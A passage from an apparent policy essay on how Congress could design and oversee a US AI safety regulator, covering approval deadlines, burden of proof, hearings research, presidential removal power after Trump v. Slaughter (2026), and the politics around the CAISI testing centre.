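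Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 with later safety problems, including withdrawal from the market and "black box" warnings, the most severe kind of label, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines* reported that, of 313 drugs approved from 1993 to 2004, 97 were approved within two months of the deadline. Of these, 14 per cent later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. That is about 14 drugs in the first group and 6 or 7 in the second, so a few more or fewer cases would change the ratio considerably.

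The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter accepted this but said the agency's own records also contained errors, and stood by the conclusion. In the corrected figures, 88 drugs won approval near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, and 15 per cent of them had severe problems, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link*. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's head of drugs, told reporters the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready, according to CTV News.

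Haste may not fully explain the link. Riskier drugs probably take longer to review, so more of them would come close to the deadline even if nobody rushed. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Both results could be right if the deadlines affected when risky drugs were approved but not how many were. The evidence justifies caution about approval deadlines, but it doesn't prove that they made drugs more dangerous overall.

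Deadlines, including the 180-day ones in the FRONTIER Act, also need a rule for what happens if the agency misses them. If silence counted as approval, a developer could win approval by sending its evidence late or in a form that was hard to use. A safer rule for model releases would keep the model off the market after a missed deadline but require the agency to publish which questions remain open. The developer could then ask a court to order the agency to decide, and the court would not have to judge whether the model was safe.

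### Procedures for a public that does not organise

Almost everyone is exposed to the risks of a dangerous AI model, but few people have a reason to read a proposed rule on testing. A handful of developers have billions of dollars at stake and hold most of the evidence. Open procedures will therefore tend to favour developers even if the agency isn't captured, and procedures that automatically keep an agency responsive to organised groups will keep it responsive to developers. Congress could offset this in several ways.

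The most powerful of these procedures puts the burden of proof on developers. Suppose testing shows that 60 of 100 models are safe and 10 are dangerous, but is inconclusive for the other 30. Under the rule for chemicals that McCubbins and colleagues describe, all 30 would go on sale, while under the rule for drugs, none would until someone produced better evidence. The drug rule gives developers, who are in the best position to produce that evidence, a reason to do so. If the burden were on the regulator, a developer might benefit from not looking for it.

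Nobody can prove that a model is safe in every use, so the statute has to say how much proof is enough. Otherwise, the burden of proof would amount to a ban. The statute should also require developers to hand over unfavourable results, so that they can't run many tests and submit only the best. Large developers can afford this work more easily than small ones. McCubbins and colleagues noticed a similar effect in air pollution regulation, where elaborate procedures helped established firms because most of the new plants the rules would cover had not been built yet and had nobody to represent them. A burden of proof also does little if a lax regulator accepts weak evidence, so somebody must be able to contest an approval. However, a member of the public who faces only a small share of a general risk may have no right to sue in a US federal court.

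A public advocate could fill this gap. Many US states already fund an office to represent household customers when electricity companies ask to raise their prices. An AI advocate would file detailed comments, question the developer's evidence and appeal against approvals, if the statute gave it a clear right to do so. Without access to confidential test results, it could only send general comments, which agencies can safely ignore. It would also need its own technical staff, and might have to compete for them with the regulator and the developers. A later Congress could cut its budget, but would have to do so openly. The advocate might also come to exaggerate danger, but this would matter less than it would in a regulator because the advocate would not decide cases.

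Expert panels can examine evidence that is too sensitive to publish. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier studies, found that the FDA usually follows its advisory committees, and that when it disagrees, it is usually more cautious than they are. The agency and a committee may often agree because they see the same data and reach the same view independently. For AI, the main difficulty is finding experts with no stake in the outcome. When Congress set up a commission on air quality in 1977, it allowed no more than a third of the members to have an interest in a regulated business. An AI statute could copy this limit and let outside scientific bodies fill some of the seats, so that a president could not replace the whole panel with allies.

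A panel's advice carries more weight if the agency has to respond to it. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments required the EPA to summarise relevant findings from its scientific review committee and the National Academy of Sciences in each proposed rule, and to explain any important departure from their recommendations. Opponents can use such advice against the agency in court. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* describes a stronger rule proposed by the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, under which an agency could reject a panel's factual findings only if it had a reason to think the panel unreliable, such as a lack of diversity among its members. This rule would be risky for AI oversight because it would give great power to whoever chose the panel.

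A duty to answer dissenting staff is the least burdensome of these options. A tester might write that the agency allowed two days for a cyberattack test that needed two weeks. The head of the agency would have to reply in writing before approving the model, and send both documents to the responsible committees in Congress. Staff could then report problems that an outside advocate might never learn about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal process for staff who disagree with a decision. The studies of comments and committees don't show whether such a duty works. Staff will keep quiet if they fear for their jobs, managers can write empty replies, and the dissenters may be the ones who have drifted from the mandate. But the head of the agency still makes the decision, so a mistaken dissent does little harm beyond the time spent answering it.

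### The cost in time

A 60-day comment period, a 60-day panel review and a 30-day wait add up to five months, not counting the time to draft the rule and to read and answer the comments. Developers may release new models in the meantime. Asimow warns against adding procedures to help legislators with oversight, because each one brings costs and delay. Even the duty to answer comments is a heavy burden, since one missed reply could lead a court to overturn the rule and force the agency to start again. A regulator that expects this may avoid making rules at all, which helps anyone who benefits from the existing ones.

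Congress can limit the harm from delay by using the slow procedures only where speed matters least. The House's 1976 clean air bill took a similar approach, letting the EPA give a polluter extra time to comply only after a public hearing on the record, and letting the governor of the affected state veto the extension. An AI statute could likewise let the regulator add or tighten a test within weeks, but require public notice, a panel's opinion and written reasons before it waived one. Where publishing the details of a test would help attackers, the advocate and the panel could see them in confidence. These rules would openly favour caution, and a regulator that was already too cautious could misuse them. Developers would therefore need a quick way to appeal against a new test, which would stay in force until the appeal was over.

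## Watching the agency: hearings, inspections and complaints

Procedures protect a mandate only if somebody notices when the agency ignores or misuses them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for a legislature to detect this. In police-patrol oversight, legislators regularly inspect the agency on their own initiative, for example by auditing a sample of its decisions. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators give affected people the means to complain, such as access to documents or a right to sue, and wait for them to do so.

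Legislators who want to be re-elected tend to prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol takes up their time and their staff's, and much of what it examines turns out to be in order or to matter little to voters. An alarm requires almost no effort from them until it rings. They then learn of a problem that somebody cares about, and they can take credit for solving it. On this view, a Congress that rarely inspects an agency isn't necessarily neglecting it.

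Alarms can come late, however. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, recalls that in the summer of 2000 Americans learned that failed Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths over several years. Congress ordered the road safety agency to collect accident-claims data from manufacturers only after that news. An AI regulator's worst mistakes might produce no visible victims until they lead to the disaster that Congress created the regulator to prevent.

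### How secrecy weakens the alarms

Suppose that *n* outside groups follow an agency, and that each has a probability *q* of noticing and reporting a particular departure from the mandate. Each group misses it with probability 1 − *q*. If the groups are independent of each other, they all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose each group independently has a 15 per cent chance of catching any given departure from the agency's mandate (*q* = 0.15). The chance that at least one group catches it is 96 per cent with 20 groups, but only 39 per cent with 3. Three groups would each have to catch about two thirds of departures to reach 96 per cent.

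An AI regulator has fewer potential watchers than a drug regulator. Doctors, patients, rival companies and foreign regulators can all see how a drug performs. But a report on how a model broke into a computer network could help attackers, so officials may classify it. A developer may also let testers examine an unreleased model only if they keep what they learn confidential. Perhaps only the agency, the developer and a few officials with security clearance will then know what a test found. The developer will protest to legislators if the test was too strict but has no reason to complain if it was too lax, so legislators will not hear about it when the agency drifts toward leniency.

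Even 20 groups may be less useful than the formula suggests, because groups often rely on the same information. Suppose they all depend on the agency's published reports, which contain the necessary clue only half the time, and each group spots a published clue with probability 0.3. Each group still catches 15 per cent of departures on average, but the chance that at least one group catches a given departure falls from 96 to 50 per cent. Adding groups would hardly raise that chance, which cannot exceed 50 per cent unless the agency publishes fuller reports.

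Extra groups also bring more false alarms. If each of 20 groups wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound decisions, again independently, about 64 per cent of sound decisions will draw at least one objection. A committee without technical staff will struggle to tell which complaints deserve attention.

### Whether hearings change anything

A committee hearing is the most public response to an alarm. US congressional committees can compel witnesses to attend, and witnesses who knowingly lie about something important risk prosecution. But a committee can't punish an agency by itself, because only Congress as a whole can change the law. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* treats a hearing as a signal of how likely the committee is to work to pass a bill overruling the agency.

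Feinstein tested whether hearings work, using 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012. Most came from inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government departments, and the rest from Congress's audit office and the editorial pages of two newspapers. Feinstein paired each problem that led to a hearing with a similar one that did not, matching them on factors including subject, period, press attention and the political leanings of the agency and the committee. The next year, 33.3 per cent of the problems that had a hearing came up again, compared with 40.9 per cent of those that did not.

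Feinstein describes this as an 18.5 per cent reduction, which is the correct relative figure. The absolute reduction is 7.6 percentage points, so a hearing made the difference for about one problem in thirteen. For the 2,070 most political problems, including rulemaking and favouritism towards regulated firms, the estimated reduction was 14.6 per cent, but it could easily have been due to chance. An AI regulator's leniency towards a developer would belong to this group.

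A problem counted as recurring if the same sources criticised the same agency again over the same type of issue. Some problems may therefore have dropped out of the data because the critics lost interest. Committees may also choose problems that are easier to fix, and matching can't fully rule this out.

The road safety agency's record after the Firestone scandal was mixed. In January 2002 an inspector general criticised it for several failings. At a hearing the next month, a House subcommittee complained about two of them, the delays to an accident database and to a rule on tyre-pressure warnings. The agency finished the first phase of the database within nine months. More than two and a half years after the hearing, it still had no valid tyre-pressure rule, because a court had struck down its first attempt. By then it had also dealt with a criticism that its recall decisions were inconsistent,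 though no legislator had raised the issue.

Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied a problem that is easier to measure. Federal agencies make billions of dollars of improper payments every year, such as benefits to people who don't qualify, and both parties want fewer of them. Using data from 2000 to 2021, Ban and Hill compared agencies whose officials had to testify about these payments with agencies whose officials did not. The share of improper payments fell slightly in the years after a hearing. The average effect was roughly a tenth of the 1 per cent annual fall that the White House budget office had called a success. Despite dozens of hearings and several new laws, the average rate among the audited programmes was 4.0 per cent in 2005 and 5.9 per cent in 2021.

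The two studies are compatible, because a hearing may lead officials to deal with a particular complaint but do little about a large problem with many causes. An AI committee would therefore do better to ask for something specific, such as a repeat of a doubtful test by a certain date, than to demand better testing in general.

### When committees choose to look

McGrath (2012), in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, argues that committees hold hearings mainly when they disagree with an agency and holding a hearing takes few resources. According to LegBranch's *Who polices the administrative state?* (2018), Lowande cites research by Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, who found that from 1898 to 2014 divided control of the House and the presidency led to 44 extra days of investigations.

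Hearings also increase without party conflict, when one party has just gained control of both the presidency and a chamber of Congress. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, counted hearings from 1947 to 2010. They found that a chamber in this position held about 85 more days of oversight hearings a year than when the same party had controlled both for longer. The increase, over 28 per cent, was statistically no different from the increase under divided government. MacDonald and McGrath believe new majorities use hearings to revise what agencies did under the previous president. Oversight is therefore likely to be weakest when one party has held power for some time, which is also when a regulator may have grown used to pleasing that party.

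Hearings also take a lot of staff time. A former staff director told MacDonald and McGrath that each hour of a hearing took perhaps a hundred hours of staff work. At that rate, 85 four-hour hearings would take 34,000 hours, or about 17 people working full time for a year.

Committees have another reason not to hold hearings, which Feinstein calls the oversight dilemma. On the scale of strictness used earlier, suppose a committee prefers 3, the full House prefers 5, and the agency applies 2. The committee would like slightly stricter testing, but a hearing might provoke the House into passing a bill that requires 5. Since 2 is closer to 3 than 5 is, the committee doesn't hold one. Feinstein found that committees were more likely to hold hearings when their views were close to those of the full chamber, and recommends letting several committees oversee the same agency, so that one can act when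 another won't.

Sharing oversight among committees also has drawbacks. Clinton (2014) quotes the former congressman Lee Hamilton, who blamed "fractured and overlapping committee jurisdictions" for the poor oversight of homeland security. For an AI regulator, two committees in each chamber might be a reasonable compromise. Feinstein also points out that members of the minority party have no formal right to hold hearings or issue subpoenas. An AI statute could let a set number of them demand documents from the regulator, which would matter most when the president's party controls Congress.

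Much oversight happens away from hearings. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, concludes that Congress oversees agencies more often and in more ways than earlier research recognised. Lowande (2018), in *Who Polices the Administrative State?*, collected about 50,000 records of contacts between individual members of Congress and 16 agencies from 2007 to 2011. The change from President Bush to President Obama moved many agencies closer to some members' views and further from others', which let Lowande test whether members contacted an agency more when they disagreed with it. A member had about a 36 per cent chance of contacting a given agency during a two-year Congress, and a typical increase in disagreement had almost no effect on that chance. Members wrote when they sat on the relevant committee, when a programme was performing badly or when their district had something at stake.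 Lowande suspects that private letters are less partisan because they have no audience, but calls this a hunch.

### Watchers with access to the files

Hearings usually follow up on problems already on record. Feinstein found that 92 per cent of House oversight hearings concerned something that an inspector general, the audit office or one of two newspapers had raised in the previous year. If secrecy keeps newspapers and outside groups from learning about an AI regulator's mistakes, Congress will depend more on people who can see the agency's files.

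The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can look for problems that no one has complained about. Suppose an AI regulator completes 40 tests in a year, 4 of them badly flawed, and auditors pick 10 at random to check in detail. They have a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one flawed test, even if no outsider knows that any of the 40 took place. If the agency chose the 10, the chance could be zero. The auditors also need the expertise to recognise a flawed test. They may need the original model too, and a right to see the agency's records does not give them access to a developer's model. Congress could require the regulator to keep full records of its tests and to secure access to models for auditors whenever it secures access for itself.

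Inspectors general work inside a department but, under a 1978 law, report to Congress as well as to the department's head. The government's AI testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, so that department's inspector general can already investigate it. But Feinstein observes that inspectors general concentrate on matters like purchasing and staff retention, and an office used to auditing contracts may be unable to judge a test of cyberattack skills. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once. According to Napolio and Rezaee (2023), members of Congress take part in only a quarter of their own committees' hearings on average, and in a smaller share when an inspector general testifies.

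Staff may know that an agency is departing from its mandate long before auditors do. A tester who saw a manager delete an alarming result needs someone else to tell if the head of the agency won't listen. Since the 1980s, US law has protected federal employees who report wrongdoing, but it limits whom they may tell about classified matters. In 2019 an inspector general judged an intelligence officer's complaint about President Trump to be credible and urgent, yet the acting head of the intelligence services at first withheld it from Congress. An AI statute could avoid this by letting agency employees take classified concerns directly to congressional committee staff with the right clearance, rather than through anyone the president can dismiss.

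That would work only if the committees had such staff. The Senate's intelligence committee does. Its staff read millions of pages of CIA records for a report on the agency's interrogation of prisoners, and the committee published a summary in 2014. They did much of this work on computers the CIA provided, and the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched the committee's files. Staff who examine an AI regulator's test results should therefore keep their notes on systems Congress controls. Clearance also weakens political pressure, because people who learn of a serious problem in a classified setting can't publicize it to force the agency to act.

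Legislators also need help interpreting the results. From the early 1970s, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote detailed studies of scientific and technical questions under a board drawn equally from both parties. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut spending stopped funding the office and it closed, although the law that created it stayed in force. GAO has since expanded its science and technology team. Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, stress that oversight takes resources and expertise. A small permanent group of AI specialists working for Congress would make every other overseer of the agency more useful, because the specialists could tell whether a test went wrong through carelessness or bad luck.

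### Signs of drift that an overseer can count

Overseers without time to study every test can watch a few numbers. None of them proves that the agency has drifted from its mandate, and officials can manipulate all of them.

| Sign | What it might reveal | How officials could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings published, as a share of findings completed | Someone is holding back results | Never declare awkward work complete, or publish many trivial findings |
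| Time from finding to action | Neglect, or reluctance to confront a developer | Record findings late, or count a polite letter as action |
| Vacancies in technical posts | The agency is losing its ability to test | Abolish empty posts, or fill them with unqualified people |
| Edits ordered from above | Political appointees are changing the conclusions | Give orders by telephone, or let staff soften their own drafts |
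| Logged meetings with industry | Developers have better access than their critics | Meet through trade associations, or leave informal calls out of the log |

Suppose the regulator publishes 30 of 40 findings one year and 12 of 40 the next. It may be hiding failures, or it may have tested more models whose weaknesses would be dangerous to reveal. Someone with clearance has to read the 28 unpublished findings to find out. Officials could also disguise the drop by calling 20 of the 40 unfinished, which would raise the published share from 30 to 60 per cent. To prevent this, the statute could require the agency to register every test before it begins, with the model, the purpose and the expected finishing date. Congress could see the full register in confidence, and the public only the totals. Inspectors could check other records by comparing a random selection of drafts with the final reports,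 or officials' diaries with the log of meetings.

An agency's performance figures can worsen because it is doing its job more thoroughly. Ban and Hill found that measured rates of improper payments rose in the year of a hearing, probably because officials were looking harder for mistakes. An AI regulator that tested more thoroughly would likewise find more dangerous abilities and might take longer to deal with them. If legislators punish every bad figure, officials will learn not to look for problems.

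### When overseers push an agency off its mandate

The evidence that hearings change agencies' behaviour is only partly reassuring, because the changes follow the wishes of the current Congress, which may differ from those of the Congress that wrote the law. MacDonald and McGrath describe how enforcement at the US agency for equal employment fell sharply in the 1980s after President Reagan's appointee took over its legal office, although the law had not changed. They note that committees could use hearings under the next Democratic president to revive enforcement, again without a new law. In this case, oversight may have brought the agency back to its mandate. But a majority that wanted less enforcement than the statute required could use the same method to move an agency away from its mandate, which would be coalitional drift.

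Private pressure can have the same effect. *Legislators as lobbyists* (2019) found that the US Department of Labor was more likely to reverse a decision when legislators asked it to. Some of those reversals may have corrected mistakes. But a member of Congress whose district depends on a developer's data centres has a reason to ask an AI regulator to drop an inconvenient test, and opponents have no chance to object if the request is made privately.

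Harsh oversight may also damage an agency that has done nothing wrong. Marvel and McGrath, in *Congress as manager*, argue that hearings held to make agencies more responsive can hurt staff morale and, in the long run, performance. AI testers who could earn far more at a developer may leave after a few hostile hearings.

Congress could reduce these risks by requiring the regulator to record every legislator's request to change a particular decision, and to publish it once any need for secrecy has passed. If the regulator agreed to a request, it would have to cite the part of the statute that justified the change. Legislators could still ask why a test took six months or why a report never appeared, since such questions leave the decision with the regulator.

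## Who appoints, directs and dismisses the regulator

A member of Congress can only ask a regulator to drop a test, but a president can usually give the order and dismiss an official who refuses. Anyone drafting an AI statute therefore has to decide how much of this power to leave with future presidents, whose views on AI nobody can predict.

### Control or insulation

In a 1989 commentary on work by McCubbins and colleagues, the economist Murray Horn and the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle described a trade-off between two kinds of drift. Close political control limits bureaucratic drift, in which officials depart from the mandate on their own, but exposes the agency to coalitional drift, because an obedient agency will follow whoever wins the next election. Insulating the agency, through features such as fixed terms, protected budgets or limits on dismissal, makes it harder for later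 politicians to steer but gives officials more room to drift.

On the scale of strictness used earlier, suppose Congress settles on 5 for AI testing, the regulator's staff prefer 7, and the next president is equally likely to want 2 or 8. As in the delegation model, the enacting Congress's loss is the square of the gap between the strictness it chose and the strictness the regulator applies. A regulator insulated from the president applies 7, for a loss of 4. One that obeys the president applies 2 or 8, for a loss of 9 either way. If presidents only ever wanted 4 or 6, the loss under an obedient regulator would be just 1, and Congress would do better without insulation. The choice therefore depends on whether Congress expects to disagree more with the regulator's staff or with later presidents.

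Sharing control between the president and the staff can produce a smaller average loss than giving either full control. If each decision gives the president's view a weight of 30 per cent and the staff's view 70 per cent, testing is 7.3 under the strict president and 5.5 under the lax one, and the average loss is about 2.8. Real institutions cannot set these weights exactly, but each protection shifts the balance a little.

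### Whether insulation lasts

An agency's insulation may not last, because a new majority that dislikes the agency's policy can also repeal its protections. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested this on 423 US federal agencies that began work between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 59 per cent of them had ended, though Lewis counted major reorganisations as endings, and another body nearly always took over the work.

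Insulated agencies lasted longer. Lewis's model estimates the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so each estimate converts into a multiplier.

| Feature | Typical lifetime, other things equal |
|---|---|
| Created by statute rather than by executive action | × 1.6 |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | × 4.1 |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | × 1.5 |
| Limits on how many leaders may come from one party | × 3.2 |
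| Run by a board or commission | × 0.5 |

Compared with a similar agency with a single head, a commission lasted about half as long if it had neither fixed terms nor party limits, and about two and a half times as long if it had both (0.5 × 1.5 × 3.2). The estimate for fixed terms is the least certain and could be due to chance.

Lewis thinks Congress spares insulated agencies because it likes what they do. The views of a typical member of Congress change more slowly than those of successive presidents, so an agency that no president can steer should stay closer to Congress's views. In the 1930s, Harry Truman, then a senator, argued for putting waterways under an independent commission instead of a cabinet department, saying that "Transportation should be no political football." But Lewis had to assume that insulated agencies stayed closer to Congress, because he had no measure of policy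 that worked across agencies.

An agency can also keep its structure while its decisions change. Lewis cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments, even though its members serve fixed terms.

Direct evidence that design affects agencies' decisions is scarce. Berry and Gersen (2017), in *Agency Design and Political Control*, explain that an agency's structure seldom changes, so researchers can rarely compare its behaviour before and after. Nor can they compare how responsive different kinds of decisions, such as a pollution rule and a blocked merger, were to politicians. Berry and Gersen therefore studied a task many agencies share, distributing federal money to congressional districts. They found that the number of political appointees in an agency's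 senior posts affected how responsive its spending was to politics. Distributing grants is very different from testing AI systems for safety, but the result suggests that Congress should consider both who leads an AI regulator and how many of its managers a president can appoint, and should limit that number.

### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

For ninety years Congress could protect members of regulatory commissions from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and its statute let a president remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of these grounds and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme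 Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. Nobody can do that alone, so a president needs officers and must be free to dismiss any he can no longer answer for. The opinion relies on a debate in the first Congress in 1789 and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which let a president dismiss a postmaster. The Federal Trade Commission makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues them in court. The Court held that all three are executive powers, and that the limit on dismissal therefore violated the separation of powers.

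The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same limit at the same agency. The earlier Court had called the commission's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that it exercised no executive power. An AI regulator that wrote testing rules or ordered a developer to hold back a model would plainly exercise executive power. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) concludes that the decision rules out an independent federal commission, one of the most popular proposals for governing AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system under an "independent oversight body", and AI executives endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023.

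The Court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception, to the extent that the Reserve follows the tradition of the early national banks. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the limits on dismissing the Reserve's governors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It did not decide whether its ruling covers specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It also did not explicitly settle whether a president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", such as those whom the head of an agency appoints and supervises. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule, and predicted chaos in the lower courts.

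The most useful opening for AI oversight is the Court's statement that Congress may still set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. The Court pointed to an older case that distinguished suing people from investigating and informing. Congress could therefore probably bar the president from dismissing the head of an office that tested AI models and reported to Congress but had no power to issue orders. The office's weakness would be getting access to models, because the authority to sue developers who refused to hand them over would probably count as executive power. If the office relied on an executive agency to enforce access, a president could tell that agency to stop.

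The ruling also creates a risk that Congress will give an AI commission sweeping powers because it is meant to be independent, and the president will end up controlling them. In earlier cases the Court struck down an unlawful protection from dismissal but left the agency's powers intact. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, asked whether Congress would have delegated so much had it known this would happen. Taking the powers back would probably require enough votes to override a veto. A new statute could address this in advance by making certain powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection that goes with them.

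### The democratic case for presidential control

The majority saw presidential control as desirable because it makes one elected person responsible, so voters who dislike a decision "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". Voters have no such control over commissioners, who are not elected. In the Court's view, an agency outside the president's control is still subject to politics, because it often becomes more dependent on Congress.

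Gorsuch adds that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former congressman whose main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party. Humphrey also had close ties to timber interests in the northwest that one of the commission's investigations had hurt. Limits on dismissal protect officials like him just as well as they protect impartial experts. If developers managed to get a friend appointed to an AI commission, a fixed term would keep that person in office.

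Presidential control has practical advantages too. A president can bring the Commerce Department, the military and the intelligence agencies together within hours if a dangerous model is spreading. And if voters elect a president who has promised stricter AI rules, commissioners from the previous administration cannot delay the change for years.

But voters choose a president on dozens of issues at once. They also can't blame a president for overruling the testers if they never learn about it, so the argument from accountability depends on publishing such decisions. And winning an election does not entitle a president to less testing than the statute requires.

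*Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues for independence on economic grounds, because governments are tempted to change the rules after companies have invested. For example, a developer is less likely to spend a year making its models easier to inspect if it expects the next president to scrap the rule that rewards this. The institute also points out that protection from dismissal is only one dimension of independence, and the others matter more now that most regulators have lost that protection.

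### What Congress can still use

The remaining tools do not stop a president from dismissing the head of an AI regulator, but some make it harder to find a compliant replacement, and others make it harder for the replacement to do what the president wants.

Senate confirmation gives senators a say over who leads the regulator, but not over how long that person serves. A president can dismiss a confirmed head and install an acting one. US law generally limits acting service to 210 days, with extensions while a nomination is pending. An AI statute could name a senior career official as the automatic stand-in. The law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau named its deputy director as the stand-in, but in 2017 President Trump installed his own choice and a court declined to stop him. A new statute would have to explicitly override the general law on acting officials.

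Congress could limit who is eligible by requiring ten years' work in computer security or machine learning and no recent income from a developer. This would keep out party donors and most people like Humphrey, but a president could still find a qualified person who would do as told. Limits on how many members can come from one party have lost much of their force, because a president can now dismiss members of the other party and leave their seats empty.

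The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require more than a simple majority for a commission to act, so that the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. It warns that the agency might then act slowly or not at all. For AI, Congress could require the larger majority only for decisions that weaken oversight. If waiving a test took four votes out of five, the president's three members could not do it alone, and dismissing the other two would not help. Three votes could still be enough to add a test. A president could get round this by appointing members of the other party who agreed with him, though the Senate could refuse to confirm them.

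Quorum rules, which bar a commission from acting with too few members, need more care. They let the Senate block a commission by refusing to confirm nominees, but they also let a president disable it by dismissing members. If developers may release models unless the regulator objects, a president who wants no regulation can prevent it by leaving the seats empty.

Congress could also require the White House to put any instruction about a particular model in writing, and require the regulator to send it to the relevant committees and publish it once secrecy allowed. Britain has a similar practice for public spending. A senior official who thinks a minister's plan would waste money can ask for a written direction before carrying it out, and the government normally publishes the direction. The minister is still free to decide, but there is a record of who made the decision. In the US the rule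 would be fairly weak, because a president could give instructions by phone or appoint someone who needs none. It might also provoke a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, but this rule would apply to the president's own orders.

A duty to give reasons is stronger, because it binds whoever runs the regulator. If the head of an agency cancels a test on the president's orders, the agency must still justify the cancellation on grounds that the statute recognises, and the president's order is not one of them. A court can set the cancellation aside if the agency has no such grounds. As with other procedures, this works only if somebody other than the developer has the right to sue.

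Splitting powers between offices, such as one that tests models, one that writes the rules and one that enforces them, helps less than it did because the president can dismiss the heads of all three. The split still makes a finding harder to suppress, since the president has to keep more people quiet and the testers' report exists in writing before the enforcers decide what to do about it. It protects more when one of the offices is outside the executive branch, such as a testing office that answers to Congress, a state regulator or a licensed private body.

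The statute's own commands are the firmest protection left. In the earlier example, a president who wants policy at 2 or 8 imposes a loss of 9 on the enacting Congress. If the statute confines the regulator to the range from 4 to 6, the same president can move policy only 1 away from the bargain, and the loss falls to 1. As in the delegation model, this limit also leaves the regulator less able to adapt to surprises. *Slaughter* has made it riskier for Congress to grant discretion, which is unusually valuable in AI regulation.

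### The US testing centre

CAISI has almost none of these protections. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. It had no founding statute and relied on developers to share details of their models voluntarily.

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that it would do much of the same work but focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that the announcement did not mention the risk of losing control of AI systems. The centre was given its present name in 2026. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence"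 across the executive branch.

The centre's leadership changed even faster. A new director started in April 2026 and lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months, as ABC News reported in November. Since then the head of its parent institute has also served as the centre's acting director. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff were more recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

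Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three centre officials due to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made.

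Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House is politicising the centre and could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view is reasonable. A testing office achieves little if nobody in power listens to it, however independent it is, and this one has a budget of only $10 million a year. If the White House wants to use the centre's findings, its testers may influence release decisions in which they would otherwise have no say.

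The two readings lead to different predictions. If the centre is gaining influence, it should get a permanent director and more staff, and its findings should sometimes cause trouble for companies the administration likes. If it is being politicised, its conclusions should soften between draft and final version, and bad results should go unpublished more often than good ones. The end of publication fits politicisation better, but officials may have stopped publishing because the results had become more useful to attackers. Only someone with access to the unpublished reports could tell.

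It is harder to say that CAISI has been unfaithful, because it has no founding statute and so no mandate, in the strict sense, that a change of name, focus or reporting line could breach. Congress can complain that the centre no longer does what it once did, but it cannot point to a law that requires the centre to test for loss of control or to publish anything. The House bill to put the centre into law would help only if it stated such duties. In Lewis's data, agencies created by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive for fifteen years than those created by executive action, but the centre's work has changed even though the centre has survived.

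### An order without published reasons

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a much stronger power than testing. Anthropic had launched its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a two-month limited release during which it briefed and consulted the government. Three days after the launch, Lutnick ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national anywhere in the world. Wilf-Townsend recounts that, in practice, Anthropic had to cut off both models entirely.

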